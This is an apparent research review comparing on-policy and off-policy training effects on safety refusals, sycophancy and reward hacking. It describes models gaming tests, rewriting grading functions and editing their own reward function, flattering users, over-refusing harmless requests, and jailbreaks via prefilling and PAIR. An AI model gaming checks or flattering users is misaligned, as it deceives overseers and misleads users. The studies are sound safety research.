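Cho and colleagues prove that safety does not drift if it is independent of success. This result depends on the reward, and on-policy sampling is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. The best policy under a KL penalty depends only on the reward, the starting policy and the size of the penalty, so a developer who could obtain samples from that policy could reach it by ordinary SFT, with the same effect on safety. On-policy distillation from an unsafe teacher uses the student's own samples but still moves the student toward the teacher's behaviour.

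Independence is easy to satisfy on mathematics problems, where nearly every response is harmless, but the theorem does not cover harmful requests outside the training set.

When independence fails, Cho and colleagues bound the change in safety by $\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi^\star\|\pi_{\text{ref}})}$, where $\chi^2$ is another measure of distance between distributions. If RL keeps only correct responses, in their original proportions, and the model's initial success rate was $p$, the bound equals $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. In the earlier three-response example, $p$ is 0.4 and the bound is 1.22. A safety rate cannot change by more than 1, so the bound is uninformative when $p$ is 0.5 or less.

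### The same prompts for every method

Chen and colleagues made a fairer comparison, because their SFT, Self-SFT and GRPO runs used the same training tasks. Their forgetting averages include two safety benchmarks, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, but they report no separate scores for these. GRPO's mostly steady average is encouraging, but gains on other tests could have offset a loss of refusals. Joshi and colleagues later removed most of the average drop from SFT by retuning SFT, so any damage to refusals may also have depended on the learning rate.

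### Teaching refusals by SFT and by RL

A model that learns to refuse often gets worse at reasoning, a side effect of safety training that researchers call the safety tax. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compared SFT and RL on the prompts in STAR-1, a small safety dataset with responses from DeepSeek-R1. SFT trained the model to imitate those responses, while in the RL runs the model wrote its own and a reward model scored them.

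For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the refusal rate on a benchmark of risky requests rose from 26% to 59% with SFT and 66% with RL. Accuracy on graduate-level science questions went from 49.2% to 47.5% with SFT and 49.7% with RL. For Qwen3-8B, RL again produced more refusals than SFT (58% against 51%), but SFT did slightly better on the science questions. The two methods differed in both the samples and the signal. The study also did not test harmless requests, so some of RL's advantage could come from refusing more requests of every kind.

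The effect of SFT depended on how well the student model matched the author of the training text. Training on STAR-1 raised the DeepSeek-derived model's score on another safety benchmark by 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, but raised the score of IBM's Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview by only 0.02. Granite was safer before training, but the DeepSeek-derived model was safer afterwards. Jia and colleagues also found that the DeepSeek-derived model assigned higher probabilities to the STAR-1 text than Granite did.

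### From another model's text to fresh samples

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, changed the source of the text in stages. They trained five reasoning models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on prompts from one dataset, using three methods:

- SafeChain is SFT on safe responses by a 70-billion-parameter model.
- ThinkSafe is SFT on the model's own text. Before training, the model answers harmful prompts under an instruction to refuse, and a classifier discards unsafe answers. It answers harmless prompts without any special instruction.
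- OPSA is on-policy self-distillation with a frozen copy of the original model as the teacher. The teacher's prompt contains an instruction to refuse if the request is harmful and an instruction to help if it is harmless.

The table shows averages over the five models. The safety score is 100 minus the average failure rate on five tests, three with harmful requests and two with harmless ones.

| Training | Harmful responses (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Safety score | Reasoning and coding (%) |
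|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 0.7 | 67.2 | 68.3 |
| SafeChain | 41.3 | 1.6 | 74.5 | 63.8 |
| ThinkSafe | 17.2 | 9.9 | 85.7 | 64.8 |
| OPSA | 12.5 | 7.0 | 89.7 | 67.9 |

Moving from SafeChain to ThinkSafe added 11 points of safety, nearly three times as much as moving from ThinkSafe to OPSA. But the gain reflects changes in both the source of the responses and their content, which ThinkSafe's instruction altered. Refusals of harmless requests also rose sixfold, which suggests that the model learned to refuse more readily.

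Moving from ThinkSafe to OPSA raised safety scores by 4 points and reasoning scores by 3. Fu and colleagues attribute these gains to on-policy training, but OPSA also computes its loss over the whole vocabulary instead of only the written tokens, and adds an instruction to help with harmless requests. Applying OPSA's loss to ThinkSafe's fixed responses would separate the effect of the loss from that of the sampling, but the paper doesn't include that experiment. In a comparison of loss functions on the smallest model, the direction of the KL divergence made little difference to safety scores, which ranged from 88.2 to 88.8.

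The choice of instruction mattered far more. In smaller runs with 96 harmful prompts, the researchers varied the refusal instruction in the teacher's prompt. Training with a weak instruction, which turned only 11% of the smallest model's responses from unsafe to safe, raised the average safety score from 59.8 to 64.2. Training with a strong one, which turned 77.5%, raised it to 84.4. All of these runs were on-policy, so training on the student's own samples improved safety little unless the teacher's signal strongly favored refusal.

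Fresh samples from the student may help most when a response begins by complying with a harmful request. The refusal instruction changes the teacher's probabilities mainly in the first ten or so tokens, where a response commits to complying or refusing. ThinkSafe's filtered examples contain few compliant openings from which a student could learn to recover, but an OPSA student generates such openings itself during training.

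Results on prefilling attacks, in which an attacker forces a response to begin with a compliant phrase, fit this explanation. OPSA did better than ThinkSafe against these attacks in all five models. In the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, for example, the attacks succeeded 3.6% of the time with OPSA and 14.3% with ThinkSafe. Against the PAIR attack, in which another model revises its request after each failure, OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe in three of the five models.

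### An independent retest

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EOPSA*, retested these methods and GRPO on two Qwen3 models and a DeepSeek model. Averaged over the three models, the results were:

| Training | Harmful prompts handled safely (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Reasoning and coding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0 | 0.9 | 68.0 |
| ThinkSafe | 81.0 | 3.2 | 66.4 |
| GRPO | 88.1 | 9.7 | 65.9 |
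| OPSA | 92.9 | 9.9 | 66.4 |

OPSA was again safer than ThinkSafe, but it refused three times as many harmless requests and did not preserve reasoning any better. OPSA's safety gain is therefore more certain than the smaller safety tax found in the original experiments. The two groups used different tests to measure refusals of harmless requests, which may explain part of the difference in their results.

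Liu and colleagues also found a weakness in on-policy samples. Early in training, the student often writes a long harmful response. The longer the response gets, the less often the teacher can steer it back to safety, even with the refusal instruction, so the teacher's scores on later tokens provide poor guidance.

EOPSA keeps the student's responses short until the teacher can steer longer ones back to safety. It trains only on tokens where the teacher's preferred word signals a turn toward caution, such as "check" in place of "make". On Qwen3-1.7B, the student responded safely to 83.5% of harmful prompts after ordinary on-policy self-distillation. Selecting the tokens raised this to 89.2%, and also limiting the length raised it to 91.2%. The student wrote its own text in every run, so on-policy sampling doesn't explain the gain, most of which came from selecting the tokens.

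### Making refusals last

A model can pass every safety test and still lose its refusals in later training, even if its safety training was on-policy. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) trained five models to behave safely with GRPO, an on-policy method, then fine-tuned them on grade-school mathematics at several learning rates. The models' safety rewards fell as their KL divergence from the safety-trained versions increased, although larger models lost less.

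The researchers therefore changed what the safety training rewards. Their method, FRPO, maximizes the lowest average reward that any policy within a chosen KL distance could have. The most damaging policy within that distance favors low-reward responses, with weights proportional to $e^{-r/\lambda}$. This leads to the objective

$$-\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}\big],$$

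where a smaller $\lambda$ guards against larger changes. As $\lambda$ grows, the objective approaches the ordinary average reward.

Suppose a refusal earns 1 and compliance earns 0. Raising the refusal rate from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.009 to the average reward, but with $\lambda=0.25$ it adds 0.094 to FRPO's objective. FRPO therefore keeps training the model to refuse after refusals have become common, which leaves less compliance for later training to amplify. Sabbaghi and colleagues report that FRPO greatly reduced the loss of safety under both later SFT and later RL. FRPO and GRPO sample responses in the same way, so the improvement comes from the new objective.

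*Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) describes an attempt to transfer durable refusals from a teacher model, SafeLM, to student models. SafeLM's developers rewrote unsafe web text or turned it into refusals before pretraining. Safety learned in pretraining survives later fine-tuning well, but SafeLM is weak at general tasks. The students started from SmolLM2-1.7B, SafeLM's ordinary counterpart, and also trained on standard safety and instruction data. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on grade-school mathematics. The table's middle columns show how often harmful requests succeeded before and after that fine-tuning.

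| Model | Before (%) | After (%) | General ability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM with standard safety training | 0.2 | 0.8 | 27.4 |
| SmolLM2, standard safety training only | 2.6 | 14.2 | 48.0 |
| SmolLM2, on-policy distillation from an ordinary safety-trained teacher | 1.8 | 15.8 | 48.1 |
| SmolLM2, off-policy distillation from SafeLM | 0.3 | 15.5 | 46.5 |
| SmolLM2, on-policy distillation from SafeLM | 0.2 | 5.2 | 48.2 |

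Two students distilled from SafeLM, one on-policy and one off-policy, looked equally safe before the mathematics training. Afterwards, harmful requests succeeded three times as often with the off-policy student as with the on-policy one. On-policy distillation from the ordinary teacher did not give this protection, so the benefit required both SafeLM as the teacher and the on-policy method.

Here too, the loss differed along with the samples, because Shang and colleagues minimized reverse KL on the student's text and forward KL on the teacher's. Askin and colleagues had found that when the loss was the same, who wrote the text hardly affected how much misalignment a student acquired. Shang and colleagues' comparison had no similar control, so the loss could explain some of the 10-point difference.

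When unsafe examples made up 10% of the later training data, the on-policy student gave harmful answers to 51.0% of a set of unsafe questions, compared with 57.4% for the student with standard safety training alone. At 20% or more, the on-policy student no longer had an advantage, while SafeLM remained much safer.

### When training on refusals produces compliance

Training a model on its own samples can weaken the behaviour the training is meant to strengthen. In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Razin, Malladi and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to each unsafe prompt, then trained it with DPO to prefer the better one. In most pairs, both responses were refusals, yet the model's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

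The proposed cause is likelihood displacement, in which DPO makes both responses in a pair less likely and the lost probability goes to some third response. In this case, the third response was often compliance.

A simplified example shows how the third response can benefit. A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying its internal state with a vector for that token, component by component, and adding the results. Suppose the vectors have two components, one for refusal and one for how plain the word is. Let "No" be (1, 1), "Never" (1, 0) and "Yes" (−1, 2). If the model prefers "No" to "Never", DPO moves the internal state along the difference between their vectors, which is (0, 1). The refusal component cancels because both words share it. Each unit of movement then adds 1 to the logit of "No", nothing to "Never" and 2 to "Yes":

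| Movement of the internal state | No (%) | Never (%) | Yes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| 1 unit | 54 | 16 | 30 |
| 3 units | 20 | 1 | 79 |

The preference for "No" over "Never" grows throughout, so the DPO loss keeps falling while the model learns to say "Yes". Real networks also adjust the token vectors and have thousands of components, but Razin and colleagues found that the effect was strongest for pairs with similar internal representations. Removing those pairs largely prevented the drop in refusals.

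When a model that already refuses most unsafe requests writes both responses in a pair, both will often be refusals. The pairs in this experiment stayed fixed during training. With fresh samples, "Yes" would begin to appear among the responses as it became more common, and a judge that favored refusals could mark it as the loser. That correction depends on what the judge rewards, since on-policy RL removes refusals when the reward opposes them.

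## Sycophancy

Sycophancy means agreeing with users or flattering them even when this makes a response less accurate. The usual explanation is that human raters like responses that agree with them, so a reward learned from their choices favors agreement, and RL amplifies it. This explains the role of the reward but doesn't address what the model's own samples contribute.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five assistants for four kinds of sycophancy: praising a text more when the user claimed to like it, dropping a correct answer when the user doubted it, shifting an answer toward the user's guess, and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. All five were sycophantic. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

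Users are often right, so agreement alone is a poor measure of sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement only when the user's claim calls for correction. Counting changed answers is also flawed, as *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) points out, because a model changes its answer only if the user's claim outweighs its initial confidence. A more confident model can therefore change fewer answers while giving the claim just as much weight.

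### From biased comparisons to a biased reward

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the usual explanation mathematically. Suppose a user states a false belief, and let $y_1$ be a response that endorses it and $y_0$ one that does not. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, the difference between two rewards equals the log-odds that raters prefer one response to the other. With unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, the average reward gap between the two groups is therefore

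$$\bar r_{\text{agree}}-\bar r_{\text{other}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1\succ y_0)}{1-P(y_1\succ y_0)}\right].$$

If raters choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in every such pair, the gap is $\log 1.5$, or 0.41. But agreeing responses can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward. If 90% of them win 60% of the time and the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time, agreeing responses win 54% of comparisons, but their average reward is 0.09 lower. When real preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward gap can also differ in sign from the average log-odds.

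Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might favor agreement because it can seem more supportive or because they share the user's misconception. They conjecture that the second bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, but do not test this.

Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 response pairs from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, and predicted the raters' choices from those descriptions. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response won, although truthfulness also helped. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a weaker pattern when they graded three datasets. In HH-RLHF, raters preferred the more agreeable response in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a difference of 10.6 points. The difference was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on models' answers, and 1.5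 points in Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries. Much of the preference for agreement occurred where agreement was appropriate. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference ranged from +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena to −2.3 in Community Alignment, so the bias depends heavily on who rates the responses and how.

### When optimization amplifies agreement

The earlier covariance identity gives the size of the change that a biased reward produces. Let $p$ be the share of agreeing responses before training, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ among agreeing and other responses. For a trait that is either present or absent, the identity becomes

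$$p_{\text{after}}-p=\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}.$$

Agreement increases exactly when $m_1$ exceeds $m_0$. (Shapira and colleagues write $\beta$ for the inverse of the quantity here.) Suppose agreeing responses make up 40% of samples and earn a reward of 1 in 60% of cases, while other responses earn it in 50%. With $\beta=0.5$, a reward of 1 multiplies a response's weight by $e^2$, or 7.39. Then $m_1$ is 4.83, $m_0$ is 4.19, and the agreeing share rises to 43.4%. With equal reward rates it stays at 40%. The table varies the base rate and the reward separately:

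| Agreeing share before training | Reward favors agreement, 60% to 50% | Equal reward rates | Reward favors other responses, 60% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 43.4% | 40% | 36.7% |
| 5% | 5.7% | 5% | 4.4% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The reward determines the direction of the change, and the base rate limits its size. In this example, the agreeing share cannot exceed 44.4% however weak the penalty is, so lowering $\beta$ further has little effect.

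With a strong penalty on drift, whether agreement rises or falls depends only on which group has the higher average reward. With a weaker penalty, the highest rewards in each group count for more. In the earlier case, where a tenth of the agreeing responses were very bad, suppose every other response has a reward of 0. Agreement then falls slightly when $\beta$ is above about 10, but rises from 40% to 47% at $\beta=1$, because training discards the bad agreeing responses and reinforces the rest. An audit that compares only average rewards would miss this increase.

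The proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of every response that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase in sycophancy is $\beta\log(m_1/m_0)$, or 0.07 in the example with $\beta=0.5$. Shapira and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF policy among all policies no more sycophantic than the starting model. They did not train a model this way. The method needs a detector that recognizes agreement with false beliefs, and the model could learn to exploit the detector's errors during RL.

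### Ranking the same samples with different rewards

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreement above correction. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 corrective responses to each of many prompts containing a user's mistaken belief or unjustified doubt. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Three reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters gave similar results. The researchers used different instructions to generate the two groups of responses, so some of the difference in reward may reflect tone.

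They then sampled $N$ responses from an SFT model and kept the one with the highest reward, a procedure called best-of-$N$. As $N$ grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward had favored agreement and fell on the others. This test is fairly easy to pass because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the responses, but the result confirms that a bias measured on artificially prompted responses carries over to a model's ordinary samples.

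A 2023 experiment held the samples fixed and changed the reward. Sharma and colleagues drew 32 responses per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only for helpfulness. They ranked the responses once with the preference model used to train Claude 2, and once with the same model after adding an opening exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers. The responses selected using the ordinary ranking were consistently more sycophantic than those selected using the modified one, and only the reward could have caused the difference.

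Yet choosing among more samples with the ordinary ranking made the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. On those measures the preference model favored accuracy, though less strongly than it could have. But during Claude 2's RL training, the model repeated users' mistakes more often and gave more biased feedback. The RL run used the same preference model but a different mix of prompts, so the preference model alone does not determine whether sycophancy grows.

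In a further test, a model instructed to be sycophantic generated 4,096 responses to each of 266 misconceptions. On the hardest misconceptions, Claude 2's preference model chose a sycophantic response about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth. The 50-point difference comes from the reward. The remaining 25% presumably comes from the samples, since even an ideal judge cannot choose a truthful response if the model never generated one.

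### Changing the judge during RL

Best-of-$N$ does not change the model's weights, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran the corresponding training experiment, using GRPO on Llama-3.2-3B with a language model as judge. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, they gave the judge a rubric that emphasized either the value or its opposite. Some rubrics rewarded agreement outright. The social harmony rubric, for example, favored avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was wrong. The starting model, prompts and algorithm stayed the same, and the model always trained on its own samples.

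After 1,000 steps, the models trained with emphasized values agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% for their counterparts and 37.9% for a model trained with a neutral judge. The gap between the emphasized models and their counterparts was positive for all 20 values and grew from 0.3 points at step 10 to 3.0 at the end. This is the most direct evidence that the reward can increase sycophancy when sampling is on-policy. However, the effect was small even though the researchers had picked values likely to make a judge favor sycophancy, and 20 randomly chosen values produced gaps in both directions.

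### Sycophancy from data that do not reward agreement

Stored preference data can have a much larger effect. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying et al., 2026) examines the DPO stage of OLMo 3. In about half of the data for that stage, Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. When a user objected to a correct multiple-choice answer, the SFT checkpoint abandoned it 12% of the time. DPO on these pairs raised the rate to 35%, and DPO on the same pairs with the labels reversed lowered it to 0.6%. Both runs used the same off-policy text, so the difference between them came from the training signal alone.

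The result does not fit the usual explanation, because the OLMo 3 data do not favor agreement. Preferred responses endorsed the user's stance 5.9% of the time, and rejected responses did so 6.4% of the time. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was preferred 10.6% of the time. A calculation based on agreement in the training responses would therefore predict slightly less sycophancy.

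Blank and colleagues argue that the student absorbs a difference between its two teachers that is spread thinly over the whole dataset, much as in Cloud and colleagues' work on subliminal learning. Qwen3-32B abandons correct answers 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Across 15 students trained on different pairs of teachers, the logarithm of this ratio between the two teachers predicted the student's sycophancy with an $R^2$ of 0.76. Removing the 60,000 training pairs that seemed most responsible did not help. But larger models tend to be both more capable and more sycophantic, so the correlation cannot fully separate the transfer of sycophancy from the transfer of other traits that come with size.

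SFT on the preferred responses alone produced less than half of DPO's increase, so the contrast with the rejected responses matters. On-policy pairs might avoid this problem because both responses come from one model instead of two teachers, but a judge could still favor the more agreeable response.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A commercial model has also become more sycophantic after a change in its rewards. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that the update's combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting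 sycophancy. It also says that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favor agreeable responses.

The explanation is plausible, but the incident cannot isolate the cause. The same update changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that each change may have contributed. It published no results for models trained with only one of the changes. Memory is a serious rival explanation because it can increase sycophancy without any training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short user profile before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 points across 14 models, and by 21 points for GPT-4o Mini. OpenAI also had no deployment test for sycophancy at the time, so it did not track the behaviour as it combined the changes.

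### The base rate that training starts from

RL usually begins with a model that is already sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy at the start of Claude 2's RL training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in three open models across their training stages, using three benchmarks. By the end of SFT, scores had reached at least 92% of their level after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons.

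Yao et al. trace two kinds of sycophancy to different stages of training. Pretrained models already shift toward a claim in the prompt, and more so if it comes from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. They mostly keep their answer when a user objects without giving a reason, while models that have been through SFT or later training abandon it more often. In Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, abandoning answers in this way peaked after SFT and declined with DPO. Yang et al. and Blank et al. also measured a decline at the DPO stage.

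Estimates of how much OLMo 3's sycophancy increased during DPO differ. Blank and colleagues found that it more than doubled, while Yang and colleagues found that it rose only from 60.5% to 63.8% on a test of whether the model changed its answers to mathematics and medical questions under increasingly forceful objections. This test design left less room for an increase. On a separate test of agreement with users' opinions, OLMo 3's largest increase after SFT, 11.7 points, came during RLVR. Because successive training stages differ in their prompts, responses and training signals, these studies can show when sycophancy increased but not whether sampling or reward caused the increase.

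No comparison of online and offline preference training from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured sycophancy, nor does any matched comparison of SFT with on-policy RL appear to have done so. A suitable experiment would use one judge to score both stored and fresh responses, then repeat the training with a judge that rewards agreement less. Offline studies already include some of the necessary controls. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) builds its preference pairs from each model's own earlier behaviour and compares DPO with SFT on the same preferred responses. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) adds a placebo run of DPO on randomly shuffled labels. In Lanchantin and colleagues' online runs, responses grew longer because the reward model scored longer responses higher. If agreement behaves the same way, fresh sampling would increase the effect of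 a biased judge.

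## Reward hacking

Reward hacking is scoring well in a way the task's designer did not intend. For example, a coding model might rewrite the tests that grade its program instead of fixing the program. Some researchers use the term only for exploiting a flawed reward during training. Others also apply it to later behaviour that would fool a careless grader, such as writing a special case to pass one faulty test. Only the wider definition leaves open whether a flawed reward caused the behaviour.

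In the usual explanation of reward hacking, the model happens to sample a hack, the flawed reward function scores it as a success, and RL makes it more common. On this account, the flawed reward causes hacking to increase, but only if the model samples a hack.

### A hack must occur before a reward can reinforce it

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) varied the samples while keeping the reward the same. The models had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and could edit both the solution file and the test file. The training reward depended mainly on whether the test passed. A separate check of the arithmetic, not used in training, exposed the hacks.

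When the researchers applied RL directly to eight models, only two learned to hack. They then trained the other six with SFT on 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which were hacks. The models still almost never hacked after SFT, but when RL followed, hacking rose sharply within 100 steps in several of them. It reached 96% in the final test of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, while Llama-3.1-8B's hacking rate stayed near zero. The models that learned to hack after SFT needed both the contaminated data and the flawed reward.

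Every run used 2,000 SFT examples, but hacking began later when 5% of them were hacks than when 10% or 20% were.

Rare hacks can matter a lot when few other responses succeed. By the earlier formula, a hack with probability $h$ that earns 1 gets an expected push of $h(1-\bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the average reward. For a given $h$, this push is largest when nothing else succeeds. GRPO's rescaling increases it further. If one of 16 responses hacks and the other 15 fail, the hack's advantage is $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9, compared with 1 for each success when half the group succeeds.

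In one open-source environment, researchers trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode programming problems with a loophole that let the model's code replace the grading function. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of responses. At 256 responses per step, about one batch in five would contain an attempt. Hacking became dominant within about 80 to 100 steps in every unmodified run. If attempts had been a hundred times rarer, one would have appeared about every 430 steps, which is more than twice the length of the 200-step runs.

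In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, RL mostly failed to produce hacking. The research group built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit and trained Qwen 3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters. It tried single and repeated attempts and varied the mixture of exploits and the settings. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Some of the apparent hacks were real attempts to solve the problem that were faulty but passed weak tests.

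The flawed rewards were available throughout, so they were not enough to cause hacking. But a lack of sampled hacks may not be the only reason training failed to produce it. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen models do not readily carry a tendency to hack from one problem to another. It fine-tuned larger models on 371 examples of 13 exploits and tested them on 13 other exploits. When the prompt asked for hacks, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, each found about 35% of the exploits. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used about 25%, and Qwen under 5%. The LeetCode loophole worked the same way on every problem, which may be why a smaller Qwen model learned it easily.

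*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 RL runs on LeetCode problems and recorded the first step at which at least half the responses hacked. Some models that hacked more often at the start reached that point later than models that hacked less often, so the initial rate does not determine when hacking takes over. Drawing more responses per prompt and ordering problems from easy to hard each made models reach that point earlier, though neither changes the reward for a given response.

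A simulator that tracks only how likely each prompt is to yield a correct answer, a hack or something else learned from past runs how sampled outcomes change those probabilities. It predicted the median takeover step with an error of 11.3%. Predictions from five real runs of the same training setup had an error of 23.5%, because repeated runs varied so much.

Better exploration can also lead to more hacks. In *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024), GPT-4o-mini reflected on earlier attempts within its prompt while generating training data. This made it more likely to learn to game its task than ordinary rounds of sampling and selection did. In the worst cases, it edited its own reward function.

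### More hacking after training on honest solutions

Hacking can increase even when training never reinforces a hack, as ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout showed in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025). Their coding problems came with test cases, one of which was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by treating that case specially. The experiment had three steps:

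1. GPT-4o-mini answered under a system prompt that told it to pass the tests even if this required special-casing. It hacked 28% of the time.
2. The researchers drew ten responses per problem, selected for honest ones and filtered out any remaining hacks with a judge model and manual checks. This left 146 examples.
3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on those examples without the system prompt.

On new problems of the same kind, the trained model hacked significantly more than the original. A control model trained on honest responses with the system prompt left in place hacked less than before. The researchers call removing the prompt "re-contextualization".

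GPT-4o-mini wrote all of this text, but the text was still off-policy, as in the earlier pirate test, because the model would have answered the neutral prompt differently. Filtering removed the hacks but left other differences between the two sets of answers.

In a hypothetical example, a model hacks in 40% of responses that reason about passing the tests and in 5% of the others. Inviting the model to hack raises the share of responses with such reasoning from 10% to 60%.

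| Responses | Reason about passing the tests (%) | Hack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 10 | 8.5 |
| Neutral prompt, hacks removed | 7 | 0 |
| Inviting prompt | 60 | 26 |
| Inviting prompt, hacks removed | 49 | 0 |

SFT on the last row raises the frequency of the reasoning from 10% toward 49%. If the link between reasoning and hacking stayed the same, the hacking rate would rise from 8.5% to 22%. But training also weakens that link, because no example ends in a hack. The result therefore depends on whether the model learns to produce the reasoning faster than it learns not to hack afterward. Training on the model's own honest answers to the neutral prompt would reduce both the reasoning and the hacking.

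Filtering for honest solutions acts like a binary reward for honesty, but SFT on those solutions still teaches the model their other traits. In the pirate test, training on such text did little damage to the model's skills, but here it passed on a tendency that the prompt had induced.

The reasoning traces support this explanation. In the filtered data, 50% of them mentioned a test case, 32% included a stated intention to pass the tests, and 20% included a remark that a test was wrong. One included the idea of working around incorrect expected results but ended with a proper solution. Most were less suspicious than this one, and the researchers judged seven of ten randomly chosen examples innocent.

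Training other models on the same data increased hacking in GPT-4o and reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. All three still hacked more than they did after training with the original prompt left in place. Subliminal transfer between models with shared weights therefore cannot explain the whole effect, though it may have contributed in GPT-4o-mini, where the effect was strongest.

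One reader objected that filtering may have kept mainly problems that are hard to hack, where a model can talk about hacking without doing it. Choosing among ten responses limits this bias, because a problem stays in the data if any of the ten is honest. Another reader questioned the judge's reliability. The researchers had found and removed two or three hacks that it missed, and they saw the same effect in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge.

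A third objection is that the comparison with training on hacks makes honest data look more harmful than it is. Re-contextualized training on honest solutions produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on hacks alone, but the ordinary training kept the prompt that invited hacking, so that model could have learned to hack only when told to. Readers also proposed training on the answers without the reasoning, which would test the explanation directly. The researchers agreed this would be valuable but had not done it.

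They do not believe this mechanism explains why frontier models hack today, but they worry that any training that makes a model reason more about hacking could have a similar effect, even with a perfect grader.

### Hacking learned from demonstrations and documents

A model can also learn to hack without any reward. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues used SFT on 1,073 short dialogues written by GPT-4o. In each, a user sets a harmless task and says how the answer will be graded, and the assistant produces poor work that scores well. For instance, an answer might repeat polite phrases because the user counts them. Every response had the same weight, so the model learned by imitating GPT-4o's text.

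After training on the dialogues, GPT-4.1 tried to hack 94% of the chess games it played through a computer terminal, even when not prompted to, although the dialogues contained no such games. It also preferred graders who were likely to overlook poor work. But when the prompt asked for a hack, its success rate fell from 27% to 8%, and a control model trained on honest dialogues had a similar problem. Training on the dialogues made the model more likely to try hacking, but may have made it worse at tasks with many steps. GPT-4.1 also became more broadly misaligned.

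In a related experiment, SFT on hacks that caused minor harm raised GPT-4.1's rate of successful hacking from 28% to 78% on tasks where hacking would cause serious harm. All the tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, so this is a narrower generalization than the transfer to chess.

Demonstrations of reward hacking are not necessary either. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic continued pretraining several models on synthetic documents that contained no examples of hacks. One set of documents described Claude as prone to reward hacking, and the other said that it never hacks. The table shows hacking rates for the two most capable models, measured with honest examples in the prompt.

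| Model | Before (%) | Documents say Claude hacks (%) | Documents say Claude never hacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL | 4.7 | 9.1 | 3.5 |
| Haiku | 4.1 | 7.2 | 2.9 |

The effects were modest, given that each set had more than 90 million tokens, and they were less consistent in smaller models. In the XL model, documents about an honest Claude raised the rate of reasoning about reward from 0.5% to 2.2% while hacking fell. Reasoning about reward therefore does not always lead to more hacking, so the explanation of the perfect-labels result calls for caution.

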